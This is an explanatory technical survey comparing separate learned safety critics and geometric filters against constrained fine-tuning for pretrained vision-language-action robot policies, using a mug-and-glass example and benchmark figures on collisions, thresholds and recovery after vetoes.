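# Separate safety critic or safety costs in the training objective for pretrained robot policies

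## The choice and the policy it concerns

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot movements. Developers start from a model pretrained on large amounts of web images and text, then train it on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. The resulting policy can often handle objects and rooms that weren't in the recordings. However, it also often bumps, tips or pushes other objects while completing a task, and little in its training or usual tests penalizes this.

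Engineers can reduce the damage in two broad ways. They can leave the policy's weights unchanged (a frozen policy) and add a separate model that checks each proposed movement and may block it. Or they can train the policy further, penalising safety violations. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts defences by whether they work during training or while the robot runs.

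A robot arm at a kitchen table is told to "pick up the mug". A glass of water stands three centimetres to the left of the mug. The arm will hit the glass if it approaches from the left, but not if it approaches from the right.

### What the policy takes in and puts out

π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, is a typical case. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe its inputs as the images from the robot's cameras, the instruction, and the robot's own configuration (joint angles, gripper pose and so on). On the two-armed mobile robots in their tests the output is a list of 18 or 19 numbers, which set target poses for the arms, grippers and torso and a target speed for the wheeled base. The policy issues such targets 50 times a second, and simple controllers drive the motors towards them. Black and colleagues add no trajectory planning and no collision detection,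 so if the targets lead through the glass, the arm goes through the glass.

The network outputs these targets in action chunks, which are short sequences of future actions, and the robot executes all or part of a chunk before it queries the policy again. For π0.5 a chunk holds 50 actions, or one second of motion. The small open policy *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) also outputs 50 actions, and in tests on real arms the team let the robot finish the whole chunk before it took a new image. At the 30 control steps per second that they assume for real robots, the arm moves for about 1.7 seconds without new visual input. If the gripper touches the glass early in the chunk, the robot still executes the rest as planned. In simulation the same team queried the policy after every action, so the simulated and real results come from robots that react at quite different speeds.

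One image can also lead to different chunks. π0.5, its predecessor π0 and SmolVLA generate actions by flow matching, a procedure that turns random noise into a movement in small steps. *π0* (2024) gives the rule:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$$

Here $A^0$ is a chunk-sized array of random numbers, $o$ is the observation (images, instruction, joint state), and $v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the direction from the noisy chunk towards a plausible one. With $\delta = 0.1$, ten steps produce the finished chunk. Different noise can lead to a different chunk, which is useful because people reach for a mug in more than one way, and a network that averaged a reach from the left with a reach from the right would produce a path that nobody demonstrated. It also means that a frozen policy, given the same picture of the mug and the glass, may propose a harmless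 reach on one draw of noise and a harmful one on the next.

OpenVLA, an older open policy, instead picks actions from a fixed vocabulary, as a language model picks words. Its output for the same input varies only if the operator samples from the probabilities rather than always taking the most likely entry. It also does not support action chunks.

These policies differ considerably in size. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. SmolVLA has 450 million parameters, about 100 million of them in the action expert, the part of the network that generates movements. A fair figure for π0.5 is about 3.3 billion, the total that the π0 paper gives for π0. Black and colleagues list only 2 billion for the language-and-vision part of π0.5 and 300 million for its action expert, but they say both parts have the same dimensions as in π0. The gap comes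 from how one counts PaliGemma, the pretrained model underneath, which *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025) breaks into a 400-million-parameter image encoder and a 2.6-billion-parameter language model.

### What imitation leaves out

Nearly all such policies learn by imitation. In the notation of Black and colleagues, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\, o_t,\, \ell)\sim \mathcal{D}} \; \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)$$

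where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $\ell$ the instruction, and $a_{t:t+H}$ the chunk that the human operator actually performed. Only resemblance to the recorded movement raises this score. Contact force, a displaced glass and a tilted cup do not appear in it. The flow-matching version of the loss uses squared error, which has no preferred direction: a one-centimetre error away from the glass costs exactly as much as a one-centimetre error into it.

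A policy learns some care from its demonstrations, since people who steer robots usually try not to break things. But developers do not select for it. For the last stage of π0.5's training, Black and colleagues kept only robot episodes that succeeded and stayed under a length limit, and neither criterion concerns what the arm touched. Their scoring of the finished policy has the same gap. In the dishes task, the robot earns a point for each item it picks up and another for each item it places in the sink, but loses none for knocking things over.

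### Finishing a task and finishing it safely

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between task success and safety. They ran 24 policies on two existing simulated benchmarks, LIBERO (a single arm at a tabletop) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks). They left the tasks and success tests unchanged and checked each recorded episode against eight constraints.

| What the check monitors | Limit |
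|---|---|
| Arm or gripper pressing on furniture | 200 N |
| Held object pressing on furniture | 200 N |
| Peak force over all recorded contacts | 200 N |
| Movement of an object that is not the target | 5 mm |
| Tilt of a held object during transport | 15° |
| Downward slip of a held object in the gripper | 2 cm |
| Torque at any joint | 87 N·m |
| Arm touching itself | any contact |

The 200 N limit is a proxy for an ISO specification on robots that work beside people, and the 15° limit approximates the point where a cup might spill. Each limit applies only to tasks where it makes sense, so a task that requires tilting a bottle into a wine rack has no tilt limit. An episode is safe if it stays within every applicable limit throughout.

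| Policy | Benchmark | Success rate | Safety rate | Successful but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| SmolVLA | LIBERO | 73.2% | 72.9% | 11.9% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO | 96.6% | 77.6% | 21.4% |
| VLA-Adapter | LIBERO | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% |
| π0 | RoboCasa-365 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| π0.5 | RoboCasa-365 | 42.3% | 51.2% | 19.8% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RoboCasa-365 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% |

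All three percentages are shares of all episodes, including failures. VLA-Adapter has the best safety rate of the 18 policies on LIBERO and still breaks a limit in 18% of its episodes. OpenVLA's low figure in the last column doesn't mean it is safe, because many of its unsafe episodes are also failures. In the kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successes break at least one limit. More capable policies show little sign of being safer. Among five policies tested on the same starting conditions, success rates range from 43.1% to 81.9%, while safety rates stay between 48.9% and 52.0%.

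The mug and the glass illustrate a very common violation in these data. On LIBERO-Spatial, one of LIBERO's four task groups, π0.5 succeeded in 99.0% of episodes, but in 23.5% it moved an object unrelated to its task by more than 5 mm. It exceeded the force limit in only 1.0%.

The absolute safety rates depend on the chosen limits. When Fan and colleagues halved the force limit to 100 N, the mean safety rate on LIBERO fell from 78.1% to 60.9%, and at 500 N it rose to 87.0%. Relaxing the force, displacement, tilt and torque limits together raised it to 94.9%, but that setting lets an object slide five centimetres before the movement counts as a violation. Peak contact forces in simulation are also unreliable, and many LIBERO violations last a single control step. Counting only force violations that last at least two steps removes 64% of them on LIBERO, but the fifteen policies with over 90%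 success there still leave 10–22% of episodes unsafe. The gap between success and safety therefore remains under these checks, although its size changes. A small pilot on a real arm, which covered two of the eight constraints, found 4 unsafe episodes among 26 successes.

### Reward, cost and a budget

Researchers who want a policy to respect such limits usually keep two separate scores. Reward records progress on the task, for instance one point when the mug leaves the table. Cost records safety violations, for instance one point when the glass moves more than 5 mm. Adding the two into a single number would force someone to state how many broken glasses a delivered mug is worth. A constrained Markov decision process avoids that. It describes the robot as moving from state to state through its actions, collecting reward and cost as it goes, and it asks for the policy that solves

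$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

In words: gain as much expected reward as possible while expected cumulative cost stays within a budget $d$.

The constraint limits the average cost over episodes. With a cost of one per displaced glass and a budget of 0.05, a policy that displaces one glass in each of five episodes out of a hundred complies. The constraint treats this the same as displacing five glasses in one episode and none in the other ninety-nine. In theory, a budget of zero would require every episode to be free of violations, because costs are never negative. In practice, a developer can only estimate the average from a finite number of trials, and 200 episodes without a violation are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of about 1.5%.

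### The two designs at the table

Suppose that π0.5, on one draw of noise, proposes a chunk that brings the gripper to the mug from the left, through the glass.

In the external design, a safety filter stands between the policy and the motors. A safety filter is any component that checks the proposed action at run time and may change or replace it. Here it contains a safety critic, a learned model that takes the current situation and the proposed chunk and estimates how likely, or how severe, a future violation is. If the critic returns a risk of 0.8 and the operator has set a limit of 0.5, the filter vetoes the chunk and the arm does not execute it. A recovery follows, in which the arm may hold still or back away, or the system may query the policy again in case it proposes a reach from the right. The filter does not change the weights of π0.5. Success depends on whether the critic can distinguish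 a reach from the left from a reach from the right when both start from an identical image, and on whether the policy ever proposes the reach from the right.

The internal design trains safety into the policy before the robot reaches the kitchen. Developers let the policy attempt many tasks like this one, usually in simulation, and record a cost whenever the glass moves. During this constrained fine-tuning, a Lagrange multiplier sets how heavily cost weighs against reward. It rises while the average cost exceeds the budget and falls otherwise. Over many updates to the policy's weights, reaches from the left become rarer. SafeVLA, one of the first methods to apply constrained fine-tuning to VLA policies, trains in a simulated environment built for the purpose. No second model checks the chunk at the kitchen table, so if the retrained policy still samples a reach from the left, the arm carries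 it out.

The filter checks each action chunk, while the training budget limits only the average cost. The filter would guarantee safety in every episode only if its critic never missed an unsafe chunk, and learned critics make errors. A team can use both by running a retrained policy behind a filter.

Both approaches require someone to define what counts as unsafe and label examples accordingly. This is easy in simulation, where the software can read forces and positions directly. A real arm requires sensors or people, and Fan and colleagues had to label video for their pilot. The labels determine what the critic learns to flag and what the policy learns to avoid during fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues' eight constraints do not cover a person's hand near the arm, heat damage, or actual spilled liquid. If the mug holds hot coffee and a child's hand rests beside it, a critic trained on those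 labels has not learned to raise its estimate, and a policy fine-tuned on them was not penalized for moving the mug near the hand. The robot might still avoid the hand under either approach, because of habits in the demonstrations or because a hand looks enough like an obstacle, but nobody can count on it.

Safety labels can also be too strict. Of the 58 tasks on which at least three policies succeeded, 26 had some unsafe successes even from the safest policy. On one of these, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every success by every policy broke a limit. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the contact is unavoidable or the rule is too strict for that task. If such labels were used unchanged, an accurate critic would veto every known way of completing the task, and constrained fine-tuning with a tight budget would teach the policy to leave the object in the drawer.

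## Training an external critic and letting it veto actions

To build a safety critic for π0.5, engineers first run the frozen policy many times and record the camera images, joint states, proposed action chunks and what happened next. Unsafe episodes matter most, because a critic trained only on safe ones has no examples of what it should flag. Teams often add random movements or deliberately careless demonstrations to collect more unsafe episodes.

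A script then labels the data in simulation, and a person usually does so on a real arm. The label marks the moment of damage, but a veto has to come earlier to be useful, for example before the gripper touches a glass. The training rule therefore has to carry the label back to the action that caused the damage. The two main rules for this produce different quantities, a probability of failure and a reachability value.

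Finally, the engineers choose a threshold and place the critic between the policy and the motors. The critic can score a whole chunk once, before the first command goes out, or score each action as it comes up. Scoring once per chunk takes little compute, but by the end of a π0.5 chunk the score is based on an image that is a second old. If someone slides the glass into the arm's path during that second, only a check on each action with a fresh image will catch it.

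### Failure probability

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, gave the first of these quantities a form that researchers still used as a baseline five years later. Their critic estimates the chance of a future failure from a state $s$ after an action $a$:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s', a')\big]$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 if the state is already a failure and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the policy takes there, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of one step in terms of the value of the next. Training moves the critic's estimate for each recorded step towards the right-hand side, so a failure at the end of an episode gradually raises the estimates for the steps before it.

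The robot executes an action if $Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)$ is at most a threshold ε. Srinivasan and colleagues drew several candidate actions from the policy, discarded those above ε and sampled from the rest in proportion to their probability under the policy. If none passed, the robot took the one with the lowest $Q_{\text{safe}}$. For π0.5 this would mean drawing new noise until the policy produces a reach from the right, provided the critic can rank action chunks that start from the same image.

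Because of the discount, the critic's score is not strictly a probability. An action that is certain to break the glass $k$ steps later scores $\gamma^k$. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.5, the filter blocks that action if the break is at most 68 steps away, which is about 1.4 seconds at 50 commands per second. An action certain to break the glass 100 steps later scores 0.37, so the filter allows it.

The critic's estimate of an action's risk also depends on what the policy does afterwards. A cautious action can look dangerous only because a reckless one followed it in the recordings. Srinivasan and colleagues avoided this by training the critic on episodes in which it was already filtering the policy. A team with a frozen VLA policy faces the same problem, because its first episodes come from the unfiltered policy. It would have to collect a second batch with the filter on and retrain the critic.

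In their simulated tests, a lower threshold made behaviour more cautious, as expected. An agent had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits, with random noise in its movements. At ε = 0.2 it took the narrow bridge between the pits, and at ε = 0.05 it went the long way round. On a simulated four-legged robot learning to run faster, the critic kept the rate of falls to around 5% during training, about a third of the rate without it. The proof that the filter keeps failure probability below ε assumes that the critic is exact, that its training data cover every state and action it will meet, and that some safe action always exists. Srinivasan and colleagues say they do not make these assumptions in their experiments. Their policies were also still learning, with the critic's estimate as part of their training objective, so the results do not show how a critic would affect a large frozen policy.

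Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, dealt with the critic's errors by biasing it towards caution. A critic has seen outcomes only for the actions in its data. For other actions its estimate may be too high or too low, and the filter makes the low errors worse: when it draws a hundred candidates and executes the one with the lowest score, it tends to select an action whose risk the critic has underestimated. Their training objective counters this with an extra term:

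$$\min_{Q}\;\; \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\,[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{(Bellman error)}$$

The bracketed term lowers the estimated risk for actions in the recorded data $\mathcal{D}$, whose outcomes are known, and raises it for actions the current policy $\pi$ would choose. The weight β sets how strongly it does so. The critic therefore tends to overestimate risk where data is scarce, which leads to more needless vetoes.

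They also tied the threshold ε to a failure budget χ, through ε = (1−γ)(χ − the average failure rate in the last round). With γ = 0.99, a budget of 0.10 and an observed rate of 0.04, ε is 0.0006. The threshold tightens towards zero as the failure rate approaches the budget. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures during training than earlier methods, again in simulation and with policies that were still learning.

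### The reachability value and the safe set

The second quantity comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory. It measures how close the robot will come to a violation if it does its best to avoid one from now on. It starts from a margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive while the state is acceptable and negative once a violation has occurred. For the glass, $\ell$ could be the gripper's distance from it. In its discounted form, the value of an action is

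$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}$$

The maximum picks the best available response in the next state. The minimum keeps the worst margin along the trajectory, so a later recovery can't make up for a collision. The safe set consists of the states where the best value is at least zero.

Suppose γ = 0.9, the current margin is 0.10, and the best value in the next state is −0.02. Then

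$$Q = 0.1 \times 0.10 + 0.9 \times \min\{0.10,\,-0.02\} = 0.010 - 0.018 = -0.008$$

The value is negative, so the filter blocks the action although nothing is wrong yet. Perhaps the arm would be moving too fast to stop. Discounting can also make an unsafe action look safe. If the next value were −0.01, the result would be 0.010 − 0.009 = 0.001, and a filter with its threshold at zero would let the robot enter a state from which it can't avoid failure. Training with a higher γ shrinks this error, and setting the threshold somewhat above zero compensates for part of the rest.

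This value treats an action as safe if a perfect response could still prevent the damage. It is less restrictive than a failure probability because it lets the policy go right up to the point where damage becomes unavoidable. But it is valid only if the robot has a fallback controller that carries out that response. Training also produces this controller, which takes the highest-value action in each state.

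### Latent safety filters

Finding the best response requires predicting the outcomes of actions that nobody recorded, and there are no good equations for sweets sliding around in an open bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) learns to predict these outcomes from video. The method first trains a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how an action changes it. A small classifier then learns from labelled images which latent states are failures, and its output serves as the margin $\ell$. A reinforcement learning algorithm computes the reachability value and the fallback controller inside the world model, so this stage causes no further breakage. When the robot runs, the filter predicts the latent state after the proposed action, and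 the fallback takes over if that state's reachability value is not above a threshold.

One of their simulated tasks shows the difference between a failure and an unsafe state. An arm must lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them, though it may touch and tilt them. In a recorded failed episode, the failure classifier flagged only step 28, when the red blocks had fallen over. The reachability value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks had begun to tip and no movement could keep them from falling.

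Nakamura and colleagues built a filter for a real robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,000 episodes of random movement, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills, and marked the spills by hand. An imitation policy trained on bad grasps spilled at least one sweet in 11 of 15 lifts. With the filter it spilled in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. A well-trained policy spilled in 1 of 15 lifts both with and without the filter, so the filter did little harm to a policy that already worked well. The samples are small, and the policies were much narrower than a VLA policy, although the filter needs only the images, the joint readings and the proposed action.

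The filter can fail when objects behave differently from those in its training data. It worked on Skittles bags in new colours and on a new tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two of three M&M's bags, which were stiffer and held sweets of other weights. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the bag as similar while the world model mispredicted how it would move. Gaps in the training data can also make the filter overcautious. When the researchers trained a world model of a simulated car on data without right turns, the filter wrongly judged states unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the crash.

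A critic can mistake danger for safety when its training data leaves out a hazard. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model of a car on images that never showed it entering one of the forbidden regions. When a simulated path led there, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot elsewhere. A critic trained on such predictions learns that the region is harmless.

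Their remedy is to treat the model's own uncertainty as a hazard. They train several small networks to predict the next latent state from the same data. On familiar movements the networks agree, and on unfamiliar ones they diverge. Seo and colleagues measure the disagreement $u$ in a way that separates lack of data from ordinary randomness, and replace the margin with

$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\{\ell,\; \kappa\,(\epsilon_u - u)\}$$

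where κ is a positive scaling factor and $\epsilon_u$ a limit on the disagreement. If $u$ exceeds the limit, the margin is negative and the state counts as a failure, even if the classifier finds nothing wrong. The reachability computation then steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations just as it steers it away from known hazards.

They compared this uncertainty-aware filter with the plain latent filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack, over 1,000 starting positions. The policy failed in 41% of episodes with no filter, 30% with the plain filter and 20% with the uncertainty-aware one. But the uncertainty-aware filter overrode 38% of the policy's actions, compared with 7% for the plain one, and 8% of episodes ran out of time, up from 1%. A VLA policy works in far more varied scenes than those in either experiment, and many of them would be unfamiliar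 to a world model trained on a few thousand episodes, so such a filter might intervene most of the time.

### Control barrier functions

Engineers can skip the learned critic if they can measure the relevant distances. A control barrier function $h(x)$ is a formula that is positive or zero when the state is safe, and the filter enforces

$$\dot{h}(x) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and α is a constant that the engineer picks. Take $h$ as the distance between gripper and glass. At 0.10 m with α = 2 per second, the distance may shrink by at most 0.2 m/s. At 0.05 m the cap is 0.1 m/s, and at contact it is zero. The gripper can approach the glass ever more slowly but never touch it. From 0.10 m, at least 1.4 cm would remain after a full second of pushing towards the glass.

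At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies the inequality. If π0.5 proposes moving straight at the glass at 0.5 m/s, the filter reduces the speed to 0.2 m/s. It leaves sideways movement unchanged. This kind of filter usually edits an action that a critic would veto.

The mathematical guarantee covers only the quantities in the formula. It holds only if the measured distance is right, the arm follows the commanded speed, and the glass stays put or the formula includes its motion. For a heavy arm that takes time to brake, $h$ must include speed as well as distance.

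### AEGIS and ATACOM

A VLA policy does not measure distances, so another system has to supply them. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a system called AEGIS. A general vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to get in the robot's way. An object detector finds it in the image, and two depth cameras, one in front and one behind, are used to turn that region into a cloud of 3D points. AEGIS discards the farthest 20% of the points as noise, fits the smallest enclosing ellipsoid around the rest and places another around the gripper. A control barrier function then keeps the two ellipsoids apart, with α = 10, which is considerably more permissive than in the example above.

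To test it, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO from the LIBERO tasks, with 32 scenarios that contain obstacles and 1,600 episodes. These are their figures when the filter could adjust both the gripper's position and its orientation:

| Task group | Collision avoided, π0.5 | Collision avoided, AEGIS | Task success, π0.5 | Task success, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
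| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Collision avoidance improves fourfold. Average success also rises, because the unfiltered policy often knocks over an obstacle that then blocks its target. The gain in success probably depends on the benchmark, since SafeLIBERO deliberately places obstacles in the way and π0.5 hits something in more than four out of five episodes. A filter would improve success less in scenes where collisions rarely cause the task to fail.

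On the long tasks, success fell by eight points. Hu and colleagues observe that AEGIS can push the arm into positions that are rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and that the policy may then fail to get back to the goal. In a physical experiment with π0.5, the filter avoided obstacles in two tasks, but the comparison is in a video, without success rates.

The robot still hit something in almost a third of episodes, despite the mathematical guarantee. Hu and colleagues attribute this mainly to perception errors. The vision-language model names the wrong object, the detector picks the wrong location, or noise removal deletes part of the obstacle. The filter also constrains only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit the obstacle. AEGIS accounts for only one obstacle at a time, so it doesn't protect any others nearby.

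*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) adds a different geometric layer, ATACOM, to the general-purpose robot policy Octo. ATACOM needs the full state of the system, its equations of motion and a smooth formula for every constraint. At each moment, it uses these to compute which directions of movement keep all constraints satisfied, and it converts the policy's command into a movement along those directions. As long as the formulas are right, the policy's commands cannot produce an unsafe movement.

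Tölle and colleagues tested the ATACOM layer on a physical robot that plays air hockey. The arm had to hit a puck into a goal while keeping its end on the table surface, avoiding collisions with the table and staying within the arm's joint limits. They first trained Octo further on demonstrations of this task, then ran versions from several stages of that training with and without the layer. With the layer, the robot stayed within the constraints at every stage. Without it, violations grew as training went on, and the robot scored less often. The task suits the method because the table does not move and its position is known exactly. A kitchen table with a glass on it would require a new formula and a measured position for every object.

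### What each filter needs to know

| Filter | Knowledge of the scene | Hazards it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-probability critic | Labelled episodes from similar scenes, including violations | Any harm that the labels leave out |
| Latent safety filter | The same, plus enough varied movement to learn how objects respond | Harm that leaves no trace in images or joint readings, such as heat |
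| AEGIS | Name, position and shape of one obstacle | Spills, tilting, grip force, contact by the forearm, a second obstacle |
| ATACOM | Robot state, equations of motion, a formula for each constraint | Anything without a smooth formula or a measured position |

The learned filters can represent a spill because a person can recognise one in an image and label it. The geometric filters can't, unless someone finds a formula that stands in for it, such as a limit on the mug's tilt. But they can protect an object that was in no training episode, if the cameras locate it. An ellipsoid around an open bowl or drawer also covers the space inside it, so a filter that treats the bowl as an obstacle would keep the gripper from reaching in.

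### Setting the threshold

All the filters with a learned critic need a cut-off, and moving it trades missed hazards against needless vetoes. Nakamura and colleagues measured this trade-off on the task with the red and green blocks. They trained a failure-probability critic of the 2020 kind inside the same world model as their own filter and ran each version for 50 episodes.

| Filter | Success without violation | Violation | Task unfinished |
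|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Failure probability, ε = 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Failure probability, ε = 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability value, threshold 0.4 | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving ε prevented three more violations in 50 episodes but left the robot stuck in most episodes. The reachability filter completed the task much more often, but its 20% violation rate is only one episode below the strict critic's 22%. The comparison used two thresholds for the older method and only one for the reachability filter, so we can't tell how sensitive the filter is to its threshold. A plausible advantage of the filter is that its scale has a natural boundary between safe and unsafe at zero, which a probability scale lacks.

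Even an accurate critic produces many false alarms if danger is rare. In one car experiment by Seo and colleagues, the safety filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Suppose a robot arm's critic were equally accurate and one action in a hundred were dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the critic would block 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 693 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about one veto in eight would be justified.

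Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the limit on disagreement from data instead of by hand. They hold back some recorded episodes from training, find a level of disagreement for each episode that nearly all its steps stay below, and sort these levels. With 99 episodes and a tolerance of 10%, the limit is the 90th smallest level. A new episode of the same kind then has at least a 90% chance of staying below the limit at nearly all its steps.

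In the car experiment, raising the calibrated limit by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 increased that share to 96%, but raised the share of safe states that the filter rejected from 7% to 15%. The calibrated value was close to the best compromise. However, the guarantee limits only false alarms on familiar episodes, not missed hazards, because the hazards that Seo and colleagues wanted to catch were by definition absent from their data.

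A team that has labelled violations can instead calibrate the threshold on unsafe episodes. For example, it could score 99 held-out unsafe episodes with the critic, one score per episode, and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. A new unsafe episode would then score below the threshold and be missed at most 5% of the time, provided it is of the same kind as the held-out ones. A new kitchen, a new object or an update to the policy breaks that assumption. The filter itself can also break it, because it changes which situations the robot gets into.

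Calibration can also mean that the critic's probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten chunks given a risk of 0.1 goes wrong. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, train for this directly and report a calibration error 3.5 times smaller, with no loss in the ability to tell collisions from non-collisions. Their system uses the learned risk only to rank candidate chunks. A separate rule-based check of geometry and joint limits decides which chunks the robot may execute, so an error in the learned risk can lead to a poor choice among permitted chunks but cannot admit a forbidden one.

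On LIBERO's long tasks, combining the rule-based check with the learned ranking succeeded 7 percentage points more often than the rule-based check alone across 600 episodes. The combination's 3-point lead over the learned ranking alone was not statistically significant. Zhong and colleagues, who work at a robotics company, also report that the share of collisions their critic misses fell from 21% to 14% "at matched recall". That is hard to interpret, because recall is the share of collisions a critic catches, so two critics with equal recall miss the same share.

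## What the robot does after a veto

A veto only stops the robot from executing one action chunk. The arm is still where it was, perhaps with something in its gripper, and a frozen policy may well propose a similar movement when the system queries it again. Whether the glass breaks and whether the robot ever picks up the mug both depend on what the robot does next.

### Stopping

The simplest response is to hold still. This works when the danger comes only from the arm's own movement and a person can resolve the problem. It fails when the danger persists without movement, as when a robot stops while holding a hot pan over someone's hand. An arm without brakes also needs working motors to hold still, because it sags when the power is cut, lowering the pan.

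Stopping the robot after a veto lowers its success rate unless it would have failed anyway. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a frozen π0 in simulation with disturbed camera images, using 2,000 episodes per condition. In one condition, the images froze on a single old frame. The paper's safeguard detected this and ended every episode after an average of two small movements. π0 alone succeeded in only 3% of episodes, so stopping prevented few successes. In another condition, the images lagged three frames behind the arm. π0 alone still succeeded in 76.2% of episodes, but a simple rule that held the arm whenever the images were out of date stayed active throughout, and success fell to zero.

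### Sampling another action

The system can also leave the arm in place and query the policy again. This takes little compute and needs no second controller, but it can't help if the policy produces no safe action. If OpenVLA always takes the most likely action, it returns the vetoed action again for the same image. A policy that samples may produce 64 slightly different reaches that would all hit the glass. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) found no safe action chunk among 64 at 43–44% of the simulated decisions where the policy's first choice was unsafe.

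Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one passes the check, but not necessarily that the passing sample is safe. *Best-of-N* steering draws N candidates and executes the best-scoring one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 268 decisions at which a verifier with noisy output predicted that none of 5 candidates was safe. There were 68 such decisions with 10 candidates, 3 with 30 and none with 50 or more. Some candidates may pass only because of the noise. If a critic wrongly passes 5% of unsafe chunks and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one candidate passes when all are unsafe is 23% with 5 candidates and 92% with 50.

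### Scripted retreats

A scripted retreat is a fixed movement that needs no training, such as lifting the gripper ten centimetres. Bolla tested two of these with π0.5, a short lift and a lift away from the nearest object that wasn't the target. An exact copy of the simulator checked each chunk in advance. If it predicted a violation, it also checked the two lifts, and the robot executed one of them if doing so reduced the predicted violations.

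The full filter, which also searched through 15 other chunks from the policy, raised the safety rate by 11.5 points on LIBERO-Spatial and 23.5 points on LIBERO-10. Lifts alone came within 0.8 points of the full filter on LIBERO-Spatial and 3.5 points on LIBERO-10, but they lowered the success rate on LIBERO-10 by 7 points, against 5 for the full filter. A real kitchen has no exact simulator to confirm that a lift is harmless. A lift can spill a half-gripped cup or hit a shelf, and a script written for an empty gripper may be wrong for one holding a hot pan.

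Another script retraces the path the arm has just taken. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) adds a small network to three frozen VLA policies. The network uses features the policy has already computed to estimate the chance that the episode will fail. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the arm reverses its recent movement and the policy tries again. The controller stores the arm's actual movements rather than its commands, so that it doesn't try to undo a motion that the table blocked.

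In simulation on LIBERO's long tasks, this raised success rates from 61.0% to 68.4% for SmolVLA, from 85.3% to 92.4% for π0-FAST (a version of π0 that picks actions from a vocabulary) and from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5. Landeg and Tambe did not measure safety, and they note that the retreat can push objects further out of place. The script also replays the gripper commands in reverse, so a robot that retreats past the moment of grasping lets go of what it holds. That is fine if the pan is back on the hob by then, but the robot only approximately retraces its path.

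Needless retreats are also harmful when the policy is already good. π0.5 succeeds in 99.2% of LIBERO-Object episodes, so turning 1% of those successes into failures would lower the success rate more than rescuing every failure would raise it. On the long tasks, combining a lower threshold with longer retreats cut π0.5's success rate by 1.9 points.

### A learned recovery policy

Instead of writing a script, engineers can train a second policy solely to reduce risk. The fallback controller in Nakamura and colleagues' latent safety filter is one example. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier and simpler one.

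The method starts with recordings of violations, which don't have to show the task being completed. For the simulated mazes, a script placed the robot at random points and drove it into the nearest wall. For a task in which a gripper must lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, the script moved the gripper towards the block, adding random jitter near it. A risk critic trains on these recordings using the same equation as the critic of Srinivasan and colleagues. The recovery policy also trains on the recordings before the robot attempts the task.

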